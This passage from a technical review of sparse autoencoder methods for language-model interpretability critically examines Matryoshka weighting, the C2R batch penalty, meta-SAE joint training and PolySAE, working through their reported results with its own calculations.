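On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five dictionary sizes and gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, probing and one test of removing concepts, though not on a second, similar test. Bussmann and colleagues had concluded that equal weights were important, but the alternative they tested made the weights proportional to the number of new latents, which reduces the smallest dictionary's weight much more than the 0.75 ratio does. Chanin and colleagues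 don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

### A penalty across many inputs

L1 and L0 penalize each input's activations separately. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why SAEs use different latents for the same feature on different inputs. Their penalty takes the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations over a whole batch of inputs, then adds up these roots for pairs of latents.

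This can reverse the preference for composites. In a batch with each of the nine coloured shapes once, each of the six atomic latents fires on three inputs with value 1, so the roots add up to $6\sqrt3 \approx 10.4$. Each of the nine composites fires once with value $\sqrt2$, so their roots add up to $9\sqrt2 \approx 12.7$. The L1 penalty for the same batch is 18 for the atomic latents and 12.7 for the composites. In the actual loss, Jin and colleagues multiply each pair's penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the decoder directions, so perpendicular latents incur no penalty.

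They also prove that L1 and TopK favour merged latents when one feature occurs only together with another. The proof assumes that merging leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With a fixed decoder direction, this is exactly true only if the features occur in constant proportions. The guarantee for their own penalty holds only above a certain amount of mixing. For example, suppose blue occurs on 25 of 100 inputs and navy on 5 of those 25. The sum of roots is 7.24 with separate latents and 7.63 with full absorption, but its minimum is 7.07, reached when the "navy" latent represents one third of the blue on navy inputs. The penalty by itself would therefore prevent full absorption but encourage a little absorption.

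Jin and colleagues found more mixing than required in 88.1 per cent of 4,555 cases of absorption in their trained SAEs. They report less splitting and absorption with the penalty, without a loss in reconstruction. Their theory covers parent and child features, so the result for coloured shapes is only an indication that the penalty might also work against composites of independent features.

### Joint training with a meta-SAE

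Levinson penalises decomposable decoder directions during training instead of looking for them afterwards. A small meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the decoder directions $d_i$ of the main SAE. If its reconstruction of a direction is $\hat d_i$, the main SAE pays

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a very poor one. The main loss includes the average of $p_i$ over all latents, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_2$. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE held fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE.

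If the meta-SAE has latents for "blue" and "square", it can reconstruct a "blue square" latent perfectly, so the composite receives the full penalty. An atomic "blue" latent would receive it too. The method discourages composites only because the meta-SAE is too small to copy most directions and has to represent those that many latents share.

For GPT-2 large, the main SAE had 20,480 latents and the meta-SAE 1,800. Levinson compared it with an SAE trained alone, using a measure of how often two latents fire together relative to chance. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ now stand for the frequencies of two latents and $p_{ij}$ for the frequency with which both fire, the phi coefficient is

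$$\varphi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} .$$

It is zero for independent latents and negative for latents that fire together less often than chance. Levinson averaged its absolute value over all pairs. In the best of nine settings, with $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this average was 7.5 per cent lower than for the SAE trained alone, but the squared reconstruction error was 9.3 per cent higher. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the SAE trained alone.

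It isn't clear that a lower phi means fewer composites. For two features that each occur on 10 per cent of inputs, we can calculate the average for two atomic latents and for the three exclusive latents "blue only", "square only" and "both":

| Overlap | Average absolute phi, atomic latents | Average absolute phi, exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (both on 1% of inputs) | 0 | 0.05 |
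| Half shared (both on 5% of inputs) | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Replacing composites with atomic latents lowers phi when the features are independent but raises it when the features are correlated, because accurate latents for correlated features have to be correlated too.

Levinson discusses several other explanations for the result. A control that used the joint setup with the penalty set to zero showed no systematic change, so the presence of a meta-SAE can't account for the result. Dead latents would have lowered the average artificially, but the joint SAE had none. Both SAEs had an L0 of 64, and Levinson argues that phi corrects for firing rates anyway.

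The last argument isn't quite right. For two latents that never fire together, phi is about $-\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their firing rates. If all 20,480 latents fired equally often, such a pair would have an absolute phi of 0.0031, more than the measured average of 0.00227. More unequal firing rates would lower the average even with L0 fixed at 64. Levinson reports that the two SAEs had similar distributions of firing rates and that the change came mainly from positively correlated pairs, which makes unequal firing rates a less likely explanation.

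Two other details weaken the result. Levinson writes that the effect grows steadily with $\lambda_2$, but at $\lambda_2 = 1$ phi was higher than without the penalty in all three settings. Four further SAEs trained alone also had an average phi of about 0.00215, lower than the baseline of 0.00227. If those four runs are comparable, the penalty reduced phi by only about 2 per cent relative to their average, though this is still several times the variation between them.

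In a separate check, a language model wrote descriptions of the latents, and a test measured how well these descriptions distinguished real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reconstruction was worse, so better reconstruction can't explain the rise. Levinson also considered whether the latents had merely become narrower, and responded with examples in which joint training had split a single latent into several meanings.

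One latent for "too" became two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too", and a latent for "let" became three. The original "too" latent fires for either meaning, whereas a composite like "blue square" fires only when both of its features are present. The new latent for "too" as in "too hot" could itself be a composite of the word and its meaning, like the latents for "the" in particular kinds of text. So the examples show that the penalty can separate a word's meanings, but not that it can split a composite into its features.

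The results for Gemma 2 9B are preliminary. Levinson trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, but stopped training before they had fully converged. The differences in phi were small and went in both directions. The setting chosen for GPT-2 large was the only one of six with a clear gain in the description test, 8.6 per cent on about 1,000 latents. One latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers.

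### PolySAE

The methods so far keep the ordinary decoder, which needs a further latent if the network stores something extra for a blue square. In PolySAE, Koromilas and colleagues use products of latents instead. The encoder is the usual one, and the decoder computes

$$\hat x = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\, g_{ijk} .$$

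Here $a_i$ is the direction for a single latent, $b_{ij}$ the direction for a pair and $g_{ijk}$ the direction for a triple. The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

PolySAE builds the directions for pairs from a few shared ones. Each latent $i$ has a small set of coefficients $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{iR}$, and there are $R$ shared directions $c_1, \dots, c_R$. The part for pairs is

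$$\lambda_2 \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_i f_i\, u_{ir}\Big)^2 c_r .$$

Suppose $R = 1$, blue and square have coefficients $p$ and $q$, and each latent has value 1 when it fires. Then blue alone contributes $\lambda_2 p^2 c$, square alone contributes $\lambda_2 q^2 c$, and both together contribute $\lambda_2 (p+q)^2 c$. The interaction is the surplus, $2\lambda_2 pq\, c$. The part for triples works the same way, with cubes and its own shared directions.

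Because of the squares, a latent's contribution is also no longer proportional to its value. Removing a latent removes its square and its products with every other active latent as well.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on four language models, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. They used TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. For the probing score, they picked one latent for each category of text and used it to recognise that category. These are the results with TopK:

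| Model | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, PolySAE | Probing score, ordinary | Probing score, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 |

Across the 12 comparisons, the probing score rose by about 8 points on average. The error rose in seven comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three, all of which used Matryoshka training.

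The higher errors are surprising because PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can. Its lowest possible error can't be higher, so training must have failed to reach it. If these layers stored many interactions that ordinary latents fail to capture, we would expect the product terms to reduce the error noticeably. The product terms may have changed which latents the SAE learns without improving the reconstruction much. The probing results are consistent with this, but a better score for single latents doesn't show that those latents are atomic.

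The best-known example is the word "Starbucks" in an article about beer with espresso. Two PolySAE latents were active on it, one mostly for "star" and "stars" and the other for "coffee" and "tea". The decoder had a strong product term for this pair, which can add a further direction to the sum of "star" and "coffee", for instance one for brands. The ordinary SAE's latent for the same word responded mainly to "Apple" and "Google". In an example with three latents, "Investing.com" combines "ing", "stock market" and "invest".

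These examples are easy to understand, but Koromilas and colleagues selected them from pairs with strong product terms. If they had removed only the product of "star" and "coffee" and checked whether the model still continued the text as if it were about the company, we would know whether the model uses that direction.

PolySAE also doesn't remove the reason for exclusive coding, because its sparsity limit still applies to the number of active latents. When the network stores something extra for the pair, the product terms make a composite unnecessary for reconstruction, but the limit can still favour a composite. Koromilas and colleagues didn't count composites.

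### Where the interaction goes

When a method removes a composite latent, the interaction that was part of its effect has to appear somewhere else. Its new location depends on whether the layer already stores the pair along a separate direction $u$ or a later layer detects the pair from "blue" and "square".

| Latents for a blue square | The layer stores $u$ | A later layer detects the pair |
|---|---|---|
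| One exclusive composite | In the composite's effect | In the composite's effect |
| "Blue" and "square" only | In the reconstruction error | In the joint effect of the two latents |
| "Blue", "square" and a latent for $u$ | In the effect of the third latent | In the joint effect of "blue" and "square" |
| "Blue" and "square" in a PolySAE | In the decoder's product term | In the joint effect of the two latents |

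Matryoshka training and Levinson's penalty are meant to move a dictionary from the first row to the second or third. In the right-hand column, this move turns a first-order effect into a second-order one, so a count of pairwise interactions would rise even though the network is the same. In the left-hand column, such a count would miss the interaction in the second row, because it is in the reconstruction error and not among the latents. Both methods increased that error. Nobody has measured how much of the increase consists of interactions, and it could just as well be rare features or small inaccuracies.

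PolySAE includes explicit second-order terms only in its reconstruction of one layer's activation vector. If that vector is the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "square", the product term has nothing to add. Finding an interaction between them in a later layer still requires changing the latents and measuring the output. PolySAE's product terms therefore describe combinations in one layer's activations, which can differ from the combinations that affect the model's behaviour.

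### Fewer composites and the network's own units

If changing only the loss makes composites rarer, the old loss was at least partly responsible for them, since the network and its activations stayed the same. Bussmann and colleagues have this kind of evidence for absorption. The evidence for composites of independent features comes from the tied-weights experiment on toy data, and the measures for language models are too indirect to add much.

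Reducing the number of composites wouldn't show that the remaining latents are the units the network uses. A loss that penalizes composites strongly enough could leave only "blue" and "square" in the dictionary even if the network stores "blue square" along a separate direction. Levinson accepts that an "Einstein" latent may be worth a place in the dictionary even though a meta-SAE can decompose it. He also suspects that a strong penalty forces directions apart where the data has shared structure.

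The new losses also bias which features are learned. A Matryoshka SAE favours features that are useful in a small dictionary, and the result depends on the sizes and weights that the researcher chose. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that this training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. If the features were units of the network itself, they should not change with either.

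Bussmann and colleagues ran one test in which they could compare the latents with a list of likely features. They used models trained only on chess or Othello, and the features were facts about the board. At low L0, Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features about as well as other SAEs, and at higher L0 they did slightly worse. However, board features may not be the models' own units, and they have little of the hierarchy that Matryoshka training is meant for.
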